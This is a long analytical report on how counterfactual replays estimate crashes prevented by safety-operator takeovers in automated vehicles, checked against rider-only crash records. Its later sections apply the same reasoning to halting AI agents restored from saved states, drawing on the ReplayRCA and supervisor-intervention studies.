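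The choice of simulated drivers can also change which driving system scores higher. On the hard scenes, the rule-based system PDM-Closed beat the learned system PlanTF 75 to 60 among car-following vehicles, but lost 67 to 73 among learned ones. A company that used only one of the simulators would not have seen that its ranking depended on the other drivers.

Whether a scene ends safely often depends on a single other person. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts with safe recorded scenes, identifies the road user whose behavior does most to keep each scene safe, and removes that person's safety margin. For example, a driver who waited at an intersection now goes ahead, and a learned model simulates how everyone else reacts. In longer simulations, this caused collisions in 22.7 percent of scenes, compared with 12.3 percent for the best earlier method. These figures don't estimate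 real risk, because the method searches for crashes, but they show how easily one wrong assumption about a driver can reverse the result of a replay.

### How the driver model decides the answer

The standard car-following model, the Intelligent Driver Model, calculates a vehicle's acceleration as

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, a its maximum acceleration, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap the driver wants. The wanted gap grows with speed and with how fast the vehicle is closing in. When the actual gap is half the wanted one, the last term equals 4, and the vehicle brakes at three or more times its maximum acceleration. As the gap approaches zero, the formula demands unlimited braking. It also has no reaction time and no lapses of attention, so a driver who follows it rarely hits anything.

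Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, encountered this problem in an experiment that closely resembles a replay. The simulator copied a scene at a chosen moment, made the leading car brake in the copy, and recorded whether the car behind hit it. A pilot with the model's default settings produced no contacts. When Laughter then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive, 30.2 percent of 4,200 copies ended in contact. Part of the increase came from the starting positions, because aggressive drivers follow more closely. In the replay of a takeover, the recording gives the starting gap, so the choice of driver should matter somewhat less.

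The assumptions still matter a lot when the gap is known. Laughter also took 745,540 moments of car-following from aerial recordings of a Chinese expressway and calculated what would have happened if the leading car had braked. Most of these moments looked safe by the usual measure, which assumes that both cars keep their current speeds. Between 0.3 and 66.4 percent of the safe-looking moments would have ended in contact, depending on which of 27 combinations of reaction time and braking strength was assumed. The share averaged 6.1 percent with a reaction time of half a second and 38.7 percent with 1.5 seconds. The recordings can't show which figure is right because they contain no crashes.

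Traffic simulators have long had this weakness. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) notes that common ones can't represent many of the errors that cause crashes, and don't properly reproduce even an ordinary rear-end collision after abrupt braking. It proposes adding driver errors deliberately. This produces crashes, but their number then depends on how often the analyst assumes drivers make mistakes.

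The driver model matters less when the outcome doesn't depend on a human reaction. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017) replayed 34 real rear-end crashes from a large American study of everyday driving, adding either a collision warning or automatic emergency braking. The warning works only if the driver reacts to it, and the share of crashes it avoided differed greatly between types of driver model, while the benefit of automatic braking hardly changed. By the same logic, a replay in which the automated car drives into a traffic cone should be fairly trustworthy, but one in which another driver has to brake for the car depends heavily on the model of that driver.

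Developers can test a driver model on near-crashes, because the recordings show what a real person did and that it worked. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, did this with 38 events from the same American study in which one car abruptly cut in ahead of another. They removed the real driver's braking and first let the car behind continue at constant speed. It crashed in 24 cases. In the other 14, the driver seemed to have narrowly escaped a crash, but the car would have avoided contact without braking. This is a good reason to replay takeovers instead of judging them by how alarming they look.

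Olleja and colleagues then added two driver models from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, both meant to represent a "competent and careful" human. One usually braked later than the real drivers, by a median of half a second, and crashed in three events where the real drivers had avoided crashing. Its response begins a fixed 1.15 seconds after the other car has moved 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane, however fast that car is moving sideways. The other model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans, sometimes in response to slight drifting that most people would ignore.

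If these models stood in for other drivers in the replay of a takeover, the slow one would produce false contacts and the overcautious one would hide real ones. A crash count alone would not have shown that the overcautious model is unrealistic, so Olleja and colleagues recommend also checking when it brakes. Their test is limited because the car that cut in always followed its recorded path. It also covers only one kind of conflict and leaves out drivers who swerved or whom annotators judged to be distracted.

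Researchers seldom thoroughly validate the models they use to generate crashes, according to Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023). Running a replay with a range of plausible drivers instead of one can at least show how much the result depends on the model. Schwall and colleagues suggest this as an improvement on Waymo's single fixed responses.

### Crashes missing from the training data

Learned simulators take human behavior from recordings, so they could avoid the need to choose a driver model by hand, but those recordings contain almost no crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested how this affects world models that generate driving video. The researchers chose 100 dashcam recordings in which the filming car crashed. They gave each model one image from shortly before the crash and the path the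 car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. Generation started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before the collision.

Even when started half a second before the collision, Vista showed a collision in only 9 percent of the scenes and GEM in 12 percent. Both did worse when started earlier. A third model, which the researchers had trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, showed a collision in 86 percent, a gap far too large to come from chance. The comparison somewhat favors the third model because its training videos came from the same collection as the test scenes, though not from the same recordings.

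Past takeovers help create this bias. When a safety operator prevents a crash, the recording shows a dangerous situation that ends safely. A model trained on many such recordings learns to predict safe endings without learning that a human caused them. If a developer then uses the model to replay a situation without the takeover, it is likely to produce a safe ending again, which makes the takeover look unnecessary.

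The way the generated crashes disappeared fits this explanation. Most often, Vista and GEM made the filming car slow down or leave its specified path. In other scenes, the picture froze, or the gap never closed because the two vehicles kept moving at the same speed. These two kinds of error accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the scenes. The first kind is especially damaging to a replay because it restores the braking that the analyst removed.

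In a smaller test, a human safety operator drove a real research van towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed its path, then braked. The researchers used each model to compare braking with driving on at 30 moments during the braking. With the model trained on accident videos, braking came out better every time. With Vista, it came out better at only 30 percent of the moments, often because the generated dummy stayed at the same distance while the van kept moving. An evaluation based on Vista would have made most of the operator's interventions look like mistakes. The test had only six trials, all at low speed.

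Adding accident videos to the training data could make a model show collisions in safe scenes. On 50 safe clips from the accident collection, the new model showed a false collision in 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of routine driving from another source, none of the three exceeded 1 percent.

These false-crash rates are too high for counting prevented crashes. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 takeovers prevented a crash. A model that finds 86 percent of real crashes and shows a false one in 8 percent of safe cases would report about 9 real crashes and 800 false ones. Vista's rates would give 1 real crash and 200 false ones. An analyst could subtract the expected number of false crashes, but the 8 percent comes from four clips out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent. The number to subtract could then be anywhere from about 320 to 1,880,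 which is too wide a range to recover a count of 10.

Vista and GEM are research models, so their failures don't show that developers' own simulators make the same mistakes. Waymo's replays for 2019 showed contact in fewer than 0.1 percent of takeovers, so false alarms must have been much rarer than in these tests, though missed crashes may not have been.

### A test with known answers

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, because a simulation can be rerun with a different action. They ran each of 186 cases three times. In the first run, another vehicle pulled out of a side street, cut in or braked while the automated car followed its original course. In the second, the other vehicle did the same thing, but the automated car accelerated, slowed or stopped instead, which gives the true counterfactual. The third run kept the automated car's changed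 course but left out the other vehicle's maneuver.

The world models received the first 15 frames and the changed course, and had to generate the next second of video. To score a generated video Y, Zhang and colleagues compared it with the true counterfactual P and the version without the event, U. An image-recognition network measured the similarity s of each pair, and the recovered fraction is

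R = [Δ(Y) − Δ(U)] / [Δ(P) − Δ(U)], with Δ(Y) = s(Y, P) − s(Y, U).

A video identical to the true counterfactual scores 1, and one identical to the version without the event scores 0. A score of 0.5 means the video resembles both equally. For example, if P and U have a similarity of 0.90, and a generated video has a similarity of 0.85 to P and 0.89 to U, its recovered fraction is 0.3.

Direct prediction ignores what the recording showed after the change of course, so it misses the abduction step in Pearl's recipe. Zhang and colleagues supplied the missing evidence without retraining the models. They estimated the distance of everything visible in the later frames, turned the pixels into points in space, and projected these points into the view from the car's new position. The world model then filled in the parts that the recording hadn't captured. The overall scores, with a range because Zhang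 and colleagues used two image-recognition networks, were:

| World model | Direct prediction | With evidence from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.33–0.38 | 0.65–0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.24–0.31 | 0.64–0.67 |

The direct predictions looked more like a world in which the event never happened. Vehicles emerging from side streets were the clearest test, because nothing in the first 15 frames showed that they would pull out. In those scenes, Vista's score on one of the networks rose from 0.29 to 0.75. This particular error doesn't occur in a simulator with fixed playback.

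The recovered fraction is a lenient measure. It was still about 0.6 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the evidence with frames from a different case that contained a similar event. A second measure, which compares the images region by region, detected the substitution. Neither measures whether the vehicles touch. A generated car could appear in nearly the right place and still miss a simulated car that the real one would have hit.

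The benchmark also leaves out other people's reactions, because its vehicles follow a script and each test lasts only a second. It is good evidence that a replay should use information about what happened after the takeover, but it doesn't show how long that information stays valid.

### Paired tests on real roads

Developers can check a simulator against reality by driving a route, recreating the drive in simulation with the same software, and comparing the two. Waabi did this for its simulator, Waabi World, and in March 2025 announced a realism score of 99.7 percent, calculated as

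realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

The distance is measured between the truck's path on the road and its path in simulation. Both drives start from the same recorded situation. The simulated truck then drives itself, typically for tens of seconds, and the other vehicles react to it.

Urtasun makes a good argument for comparing each simulated drive with its real counterpart instead of comparing overall statistics. A simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes even if the truck brakes for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for scraps of tire on the road. Comparing the drives in pairs would reveal this.

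Averaging over the pairs brings back some of the same weakness. Waabi describes 99.7 percent as an average, and a simulator that is perfect in 997 of 1,000 drives and scores zero in the other three would have that average. Those three could be the only dangerous drives. Small deviations also matter, because if the distance is relative to the length of the drive, 0.3 percent of 300 meters is 0.9 meters, which is enough to separate a near miss from a collision.

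The five examples Waabi published score between 99.0 and 99.8 percent. They show the truck changing lanes, taking an exit and making room for merging traffic, but no crash or near-crash. The result is evidence about ordinary highway driving, although Urtasun calls it "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving. Life-threatening accidents happen about once in 10 million miles, according to Urtasun, so even a large set of paired drives would probably not include one.

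Paired drives can improve an estimate even when the simulator is inaccurate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a method from the chip company NVIDIA, use the pairs to measure how simulated results relate to real ones, then apply this to many drives that were only simulated. With n pairs and k further simulations, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · [1 − k/(k + n) · ρ²] · Var(F),

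where F is the real result and ρ is its correlation with the simulated one. With 1,000 pairs, 99,000 further simulations and a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to a fifth of what the real drives alone would give. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls by only a quarter. The simulator's average error cancels out, much as in the doubly robust estimator.

This doesn't solve the problem of rare crashes. If crashes happen once in 100,000 drives, there is a 99 percent chance that 1,000 pairs contain none, in which case the correlation between real and simulated crashes can't be calculated. Luo and colleagues say that measuring such extreme outcomes is critical but not the focus of their work. Pairs also exist only for drives in which nobody intervened, so a correction learned from them may not apply to drives in which a human took over.

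In a 2026 demonstration, Waymo used a world model to show a recorded drive taking a different route. Zhang and colleagues cite this as an example of counterfactual claims by industry. A viewer can judge whether such a video looks plausible, but can't compare it with a recording of the alternative drive, because none exists. A paired test therefore has to use the route the car actually drove.

Developers could instead stage dangerous situations safely and pair them with simulated versions. In Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, a real truck drives on a track while software inserts virtual vehicles and pedestrians into its live sensor data. The truck can "hit" a virtual car without hurting anyone. Repeating the same events in pure simulation would show whether the simulator gets the truck's braking right and whether it predicts contact correctly when contact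 is likely. It would not show whether the virtual drivers behave like real ones. Recordings of near-crashes between human drivers would test that better, because they show how people responded to danger.

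## Collision records after the safety operator was removed

Replays predict what a car would have done without its safety operator, so a company can test them by removing the operator and comparing the predicted contact rate with the actual one. The predicted rate is the number of real and simulated contacts per mile driven with an operator. In rider-only driving, meaning automated driving with no human operator in the car, no operator prevents contacts, whether or not the replays predicted them. A rider-only rate above the predicted rate would suggest that the replays missed collisions, and a lower one would suggest that they included some that would not have happened.

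Rider-only records also make it possible to estimate prevented harm without a simulator. The net rate of contacts that operators prevented is the contact rate without an operator minus the rate of real contacts with one. This holds only if nothing else changed when the operator left.

### More contacts than predicted

Schwall and colleagues (2020) counted 47 real and simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 7.7 per million. In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues counted 20 contacts, all real, in Waymo's first million rider-only miles.

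Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If contacts occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 34.5 contacts, 47 or more would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and with an average of 62.5, 47 or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing these two limits by 6.1 gives a 95 percent interval for the predicted rate:

| | Contacts | Million miles | Contacts per million miles | 95% interval |
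|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted (real and simulated) | 47 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 5.7–10.2 |
| Observed in rider-only driving | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 12.2–30.9 |

The intervals don't overlap, and the observed rate is between about 1.5 and 4.5 times the predicted one. Cars in the 2020 data had 20 real contacts, or 3.3 per million miles. Subtracting that rate from the rider-only rate would mean that operators prevented almost 17 contacts per million miles, nearly four times the 4.4 estimated from the replays.

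### What else had changed

That conclusion would be wrong if the extra contacts came from something other than the operator's absence. Most of the rider-only contacts were trivial. Nobody reported an injury, nine of the 20 contacts caused no damage, and the Waymo car was stationary in 55 percent of them. Only two were comparable to the crashes in a national sample of police-reported collisions in which at least one vehicle needed a tow.

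The kinds of contact also differed. Parking accounted for 40 percent of the rider-only contacts, while only two of the 47 contacts in the 2020 data involved a reversing vehicle. Operators may have done some of the parking by hand, which would have kept it out of the automated record, and a replay covers only a few seconds after a takeover. None of the rider-only contacts was related to an intersection. In the 2020 data, 15 contacts involved crossing or turning vehicles, so two or three would be expected in a million miles.

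In 45 percent of the rider-only crashes that Waymo has reported to the federal government, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Leaving these out would cut the crash rate almost in half, so the rate depends heavily on which contacts are counted. Both of Waymo's studies set out to include every contact, but a parked car's sensors and a test operator's report may not pick up the same light touches.

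The places and years differed too. The predictions came from the Phoenix area, mostly in 2019, while the first million rider-only miles included parts of California. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows how much location can matter. It counts the crashes in federal reports that a reasonable person would probably or possibly have reported to the police. Waymo's rider-only cars had 1.1 of these per million miles in Phoenix and 1.56 in San Francisco between 2021 and 2024. The Phoenix rate also fell from 1.53 in 2023 to 0.96 in 2024.

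The Phoenix figures allow a comparison that leaves out most trivial contacts. The 2020 data contain eight contacts severe enough to deploy an airbag in at least one vehicle, or 1.3 per million miles, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.6. Teoh and colleagues counted every crash with an airbag deployment as police-reportable, along with many milder ones, and found 1.1 per million miles. By this measure, rider-only cars did no worse than the replays predicted, and perhaps better. But their software was up to five years newer, so if the replays of the older software missed some collisions, later improvements could have lowered the crash rate enough to hide the error.

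The types of collision provide another rough check. In the 2020 data, collisions between crossing or turning vehicles made up only one of the 18 real contacts but about a third of all 47 real and simulated contacts. In the IIHS data, they make up 23 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable rider-only crashes, again about a third. These collisions may therefore become more common when nobody can take over, as the replays predicted. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IIHS data leave out minor contacts and these collisions tend to be more severe than average.

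### What a matched comparison would need

The 2020 data contain the closest thing to a matched test. In early 2020, Waymo provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in the Phoenix area, of which 5 to 10 percent had no operator. The cars without an operator had one collision in 65,000 miles, when another driver failed to slow down and hit a Waymo car from behind. The predicted rate would give 0.5 contacts over that distance.

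This result is compatible with the replays having missed almost any number of collisions. If they had found only a tenth of the contacts that operators prevented, we would expect about three contacts in 65,000 miles, but the chance of seeing no more than one would still be nearly one in five. Waymo also extended the period to include that collision, which raises the observed rate. The rider-only miles run into the pandemic, when traffic had changed so much that Schwall and colleagues left out supervised miles from 2020.

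A proper test of replays would run the same software with and without operators in the same months. Waymo's *First million rider only miles* (2023) lists conditions that a fair comparison with human drivers has to account for, including road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. The two groups of cars would have to match on these too. Ideally, the company would randomly assign operators to cars each day, so that the rider-only cars don't get all the easy routes. It would also use one definition of contact for both groups, count contacts during manual parking, and publish its prediction before the rider-only miles begin.

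The test would also need many miles. If the replays found only half of the prevented contacts, the true rider-only rate in the 2020 data would be about 12 contacts per million miles instead of 7.7. A company with a prediction based on 6.1 million supervised miles would need roughly 16 million rider-only miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Waymo drove 20.9 million in Phoenix in 2024 alone, so keeping the software unchanged for that long is probably the harder requirement.

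No one appears to have published predicted and observed contact rates for the same software in the same area. Waymo has the data to attempt this comparison, at least approximately. Outsiders don't, because companies must report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies also don't have to report whether a human was supervising. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, 25 happened with supervision, but outsiders can't calculate a rate without the supervised mileage. Teoh and colleagues ask for monthly mileage by location, split into supervised and driverless operation.

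Federal reports have also become less useful for checking minor contacts. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact. The rules now set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, which makes comparisons with human drivers easier but leaves out many of the contacts that Waymo's replays predicted.

### How Waymo's reliance on simulation changes

*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) presents Waymo's view of the two data sets. Before a company removes its operators, it has to rely on supervised driving and simulation. As rider-only miles accumulate, the company can rely on observed outcomes for much of its evidence, and confidence grows with continued monitoring. The paper illustrates this with a chart that places the 2020 data at an earlier stage than the 2023 data. The chart shows a general trend and doesn't measure how much weight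 Waymo gives each source.

Simulation remains necessary because every new software release requires a forecast before it drives without a safety operator. Favaro and colleagues combine rider-only records from earlier versions, supervised driving, and simulations, including replays. An error in the replays can still affect decisions years after the first operator was removed. The paper gives both the 47 contacts and the 20 and explains how the data sets differ, but it doesn't use the 20 to check the 47.

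It also describes a "credibility paradox" in comparisons with human drivers. Automated cars detect and record even the slightest contact, but people often don't report minor crashes. Favaro and colleagues cite estimates that about 60 percent of crashes with only property damage, and 24 percent of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. For severe crashes, the human records are reliable, but an automated fleet has too few crashes to calculate a precise rate.

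Underreporting by human drivers doesn't affect a test of replays, because Waymo records minor contacts both with and without operators. But severe crashes are rare in both sets of records. If they were pooled with minor contacts, a replay method could predict the total number of contacts almost perfectly and still miss most of the severe crashes. One way Waymo addresses this rarity is to look for minor events that could have caused serious injuries in slightly different circumstances.

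Driverless cars have since covered enough miles to measure serious crashes. By March 2026, Waymo had driven about 221 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. It calculated that its cars had been in 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been, or 94 percent fewer. These figures imply about three such crashes, or one per 70 million miles. At that rate, a test of replays on serious crashes would need more than ten times the mileage of the 2020 data to expect even one.

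In September 2026 Waymo extended the analysis to more than 270 million miles and reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, or 841 fewer. Waymo presents the difference as injuries that people avoided. This claim is also counterfactual, but it compares the automated system with an ordinary human driver, not with the same system supervised by a safety operator.

### When other companies removed their operators

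San Francisco provides a comparison within one city. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, calculated crash rates for supervised cars from several companies and for the rider-only cars of Waymo and Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The table combines Cruise's free and paid services and adds Poisson intervals:

| San Francisco | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
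|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, several companies | 145 | 9.21 | 15.7 | 13.3–18.5 |
| Waymo, rider-only | 14 | 0.99 | 14.1 | 7.7–23.6 |
| Cruise, rider-only | 44 | 0.73 | 60.5 | 44–81 |

Cruise's almost fourfold higher rate may partly reflect crashes that its operators had been preventing, which go unreported, as Chen and Shladover point out. But it is not a reliable measure of that harm, because the supervised rate is an average over companies whose systems differed widely in maturity, and Cruise's own supervised cars may have crashed more often than that average. The supervised crashes also come from state reports, which require some damage or injury, while the federal reports used for many of the rider-only crashes included contacts without damage. Neither company published replay results for San Francisco, so there is no replay prediction to test against these records.

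Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A severity grade based only on the first impact, like Waymo's in 2020, would leave out the dragging, which probably added to the pedestrian's injuries.

Identifying rider-only crashes in federal data takes care because companies report them differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) notes that Waymo describes such a car as having no operator, while Cruise listed a remote operator. Selecting only crashes with no operator returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

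### Insurance claims and injuries

Insurance claims depend less on a company's own counting rules. *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues) used data from the insurer Swiss Re to compare claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. According to Chen and Shladover, the study treated miles with and without safety drivers separately. The cars without safety drivers had no injury claims. They had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers.

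The rider-only sample was too small to show what removing the operator had changed. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts it at 3.8 million miles, which implies three property claims and an interval of about 0.2 to 2.3 claims per million miles. A later study covered 25.3 million miles. Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles* reports that it found nine property claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26. The later study is strong evidence about how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers, but it doesn't compare them with Waymo cars that had a safety operator.

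Liability claims are also a poor way to find collisions that replays missed. Nearly all of the contacts in the 2020 data involved a mistake or violation by someone else, and a driver who ran a stop sign has little reason to file a claim against Waymo. The cars could therefore be in many of the collisions that operators used to prevent, yet lead to very few claims.

Injury counts have a different bias, because removing the operator also removes a person who could get hurt. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car, compared with 3 percent of supervised ones. Among the more severe driverless crashes, someone was injured in 44 percent when the car was occupied but only 14 percent when it was empty. If a company's injury rate stays the same after the operators leave, its cars may be crashing more often with fewer people inside. A test of replays should therefore compare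 impact force or airbag deployments, which depend much less on how many people are in the car.

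## Experiments that restart AI agents from a saved point

Engineers can often restore an AI agent's files and databases exactly, whereas they can't return a road to its state before a takeover. This is simplest in a deterministic environment such as ReplayRCA's, where repeating the recorded actions from the start reproduces every observation. For each branch of the experiment, engineers return the environment to the chosen step, give the agent its conversation up to that point, and let it continue.

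Other methods save the state along the way or rebuild it from logs. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for coding agents, saves the whole disk and the conversation so far after each turn. It doesn't let the agent start background processes, so nothing that matters is left in memory. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restarts a group of cooperating agents and intercepts every call to a model or tool. Before the chosen step, the agents receive the recorded answer to each call that matches the log, and any mismatch ends the replay. From that step onward, the calls are real.

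A faithfully restarted run can still end differently. Luan and colleagues tested their method on 536 failed runs, with the model set to always choose the most probable token. Complete reruns ended in the same failure 68 percent of the time, and replays from the log did so 81 percent of the time. About one replay in five ended differently even though everything before the restart was the same, so a single continuation is weak evidence of what a halted agent would have done.

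### Copies that agree with each other but not with the original

Copies restored from the same saved state can match each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times, and let a fixed script continue the run in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states didn't include the current position in the stream of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that too, all the differences disappeared.

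Developers should therefore let some runs continue without interruption and check that copies restarted from a saved point match those runs, not just each other. They should compare individual steps as well as final grades. In this experiment, the script repeated failed calls until they succeeded, so the final grade never changed and comparing grades alone would have missed the problem. A language model might respond to a failed call by looking for a workaround, and could then reach a very different result, though the experiment didn't test this.

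A model's answers can be harder to reproduce than its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model run by an outside provider, and none of the four answers matched the original. All 34 answers from a server they controlled matched. An analyst who depends on an outside provider therefore can't rely on reusing the original random noise and has to sample several continuations instead.

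### ReplayRCA

ReplayRCA, published in October 2026, is the most careful of these experiments. Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office where an agent works for an online retailer and can issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust inventory. In one kind of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, subtract earlier refunds, avoid confusing the customer with another of the same name, and notice a memo that changed the promised dates during a strike.

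Canale and Soulis wanted failures that a restart alone would not fix. They began with 78 failed runs and 65 successful ones, all by small models. They restarted each run five times just before its first irreversible action, using the agent's own action. They kept a failure if at most one of the five continuations succeeded, and a success if at least four did. This left 103 runs, of which 62 were failures and 41 were successes. Restarts of the retained failures succeeded 3.5 percent of the time.

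Thirteen models then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The score for a proposal is

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the agent's own action.

Each rate comes from five continuations, and the second rate is from the placebo arm. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, added 51.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 40 to 63. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the differences between the 13 models could all be due to chance, so the ranking means little. But even the lowest-scoring model added 32 points, which is good evidence that one correction can save many of these runs.

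The placebo arm controls for a large amount of luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted the same 62 failures at a random step, without any correction, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded, compared with 3.5 percent at the first irreversible action. One likely reason is that many of the random steps come earlier, when the agent can still read the memo it missed the first time. A replay of a halted run therefore has to start exactly where the human stopped it, because even a slightly earlier start could give the agent a chance it no longer had.

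In a second test, five models supervised the 62 failing runs and 25 successful ones live, without knowing which were which. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could make only one replacement per run. GPT-6.1 Sol added 30.6 points on the failing runs as a live supervisor, the least of the five models, compared with 45.2 when it had diagnosed the same failures afterwards.

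The supervisor intervened in all 62 failing runs, but 81 percent of its interventions made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. Its interventions also tended to come early, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. Three other models took both tests and showed no clear gap, so the weakness may be specific to this model. Still, a developer who chose a supervisor by its ability to explain past failures could choose a poor one.

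### The control arm becomes the result

Canale and Soulis subtract the placebo arm as a control. To estimate prevented harm, we instead use that arm directly, because its continuations run the pending action that a halt would have blocked. The average harm in those continuations estimates h(0), the harm without the interruption.

Suppose a person had halted all 62 retained failed runs just before their first irreversible action. At a spontaneous success rate of 3.5 percent, about 60 would have failed if left alone. This calculation excludes the 51.3 points added by the best correction because a halt doesn't correct anything.

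However, not every failure is a harm that a halt would have prevented. In 20 of the 62 runs, the checking program found only missing refunds, missing emails or incomplete emails. A halt would not have sent those refunds either, so it would have prevented little or nothing. It would have prevented harm in runs where the agent refunded the wrong amount or canceled an order it should have left alone. So an analyst has to compare the damage in the continuation with the damage after the halt, rather than just count failed tasks. The checking program already records wrong refunds to the cent, so this would be a small change for ReplayRCA.

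Other experiments contain similar control arms. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) studies how the wording of messages affects agents playing a game of deception. It includes replays from every saved point in which nobody's wording changes. Such controls usually serve only as a baseline, but they contain the information needed to judge a decision to halt a run.

### What happens when unstable runs drop out

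A run that fails half the time is a poor test of a diagnosis, so it makes sense for a benchmark to exclude it. But a person might well halt such a run, and an estimate of prevented harm has to include it. The exclusion rule in ReplayRCA implies the following failure rates on restart:

| Original outcome | Retained runs | Failure rate if retained | Dropped runs | Failure rate if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
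| Failure | 62 | 96.5% | 16 | 60% or less |
| Success | 41 | 20% or less | 24 | 40% or more |

Applying the 96.5 percent rate to all 78 failures would overstate the effect of halting them. The 62 retained runs account for about 60 expected failures, and the 16 dropped runs add at most 10, so the rate for all 78 is between 77 and 89 percent. Canale and Soulis had already narrowed 124 failures to these 78 by considering only those where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task.

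Dropping unstable successes causes the opposite error. Twenty-four of the 65 successful runs failed in at least two of their five restarts, so halting similar runs would often prevent a failure. The failure rate on restart is between 49 and 71 percent for all 143 runs, compared with 58 to 66 percent for the 103 retained runs. An estimate based on the retained runs could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the mix of runs that people halt.

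Chance also affects which runs are selected. If a failed run has a 40 percent chance of success on each restart, it has about a one in three chance of succeeding at most once in five tries and therefore staying in the sample. The 3.5 percent appears to come from the same restarts used to select the runs. If so, fresh restarts would probably succeed somewhat more often. An analyst can avoid this bias by using one set of restarts to select runs and another to measure them. For estimating prevented harm, it is better not to select runs by their stability at all.

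The problem grows as agents improve. Canale and Soulis also had a stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, make 210 attempts at 70 tasks. Only three of its failures passed the test of fresh attempts, and on restart they succeeded 60, 80 and 80 percent of the time. The stability filter removed all three. If someone had halted these runs, the expected number of prevented failures would be 0.8 based on the replays, but three if the original outcomes were taken at face value. Using only the retained runs would give no estimate.

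### Rescues and harms

A live supervisor can also ruin a run that was going well. The October 2026 study *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* counts such cases separately. Its agent, based on the model Qwen3-14B, does household tasks in a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through a run, the researchers replaced what the agent saw with an observation from two actions earlier. They then split the run into two branches. In one, the agent carried on. In the other, the software around the agent made an extra observation of the current surroundings and showed it to the agent. The study calls this intervention a refresh.

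A rescue is a task that fails without the refresh and succeeds with it, and a harm is the reverse. The researchers also tried the refresh on runs in which the agent had seen the correct observation all along. In the main group of 106 tasks, the results were:

| Observation before the refresh | Rescues | Harms | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |

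Refreshing rescued 17 tasks and ruined 10, for an average gain of 6.6 points. Seven rescues and no harms would give the same average, so a developer who sees only that figure might wrongly conclude that refreshing is safe. The average is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −2.8 to 16.0 points. In a second group of 100 tasks, the gain with outdated observations was 4 points.

The researchers could count individual rescues and harms because their agent always chose the most probable token, so each branch had only one ending. With random sampling, the counts would depend on how the continuations happened to be paired.

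A more selective policy did less damage. The researchers trained a program to predict success with and without a refresh, and to refresh only when the prediction favored it. In 300 runs on 75 new tasks, it raised the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 percent, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. It did not intervene in any run with correct observations. A simpler rule, which refreshed whenever something looked wrong, did almost as well, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

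### Why success after an intervention is misleading

The same study shows how much credit an intervention can get for successes it didn't cause. Its counts for one comparison of 65 tasks with outdated observations imply that 50 (77 percent) succeeded after the refresh, but 40 of those also succeeded without it. The refresh turned ten failures into successes and one success into a failure, for a net gain of nine tasks, or 14 percentage points.

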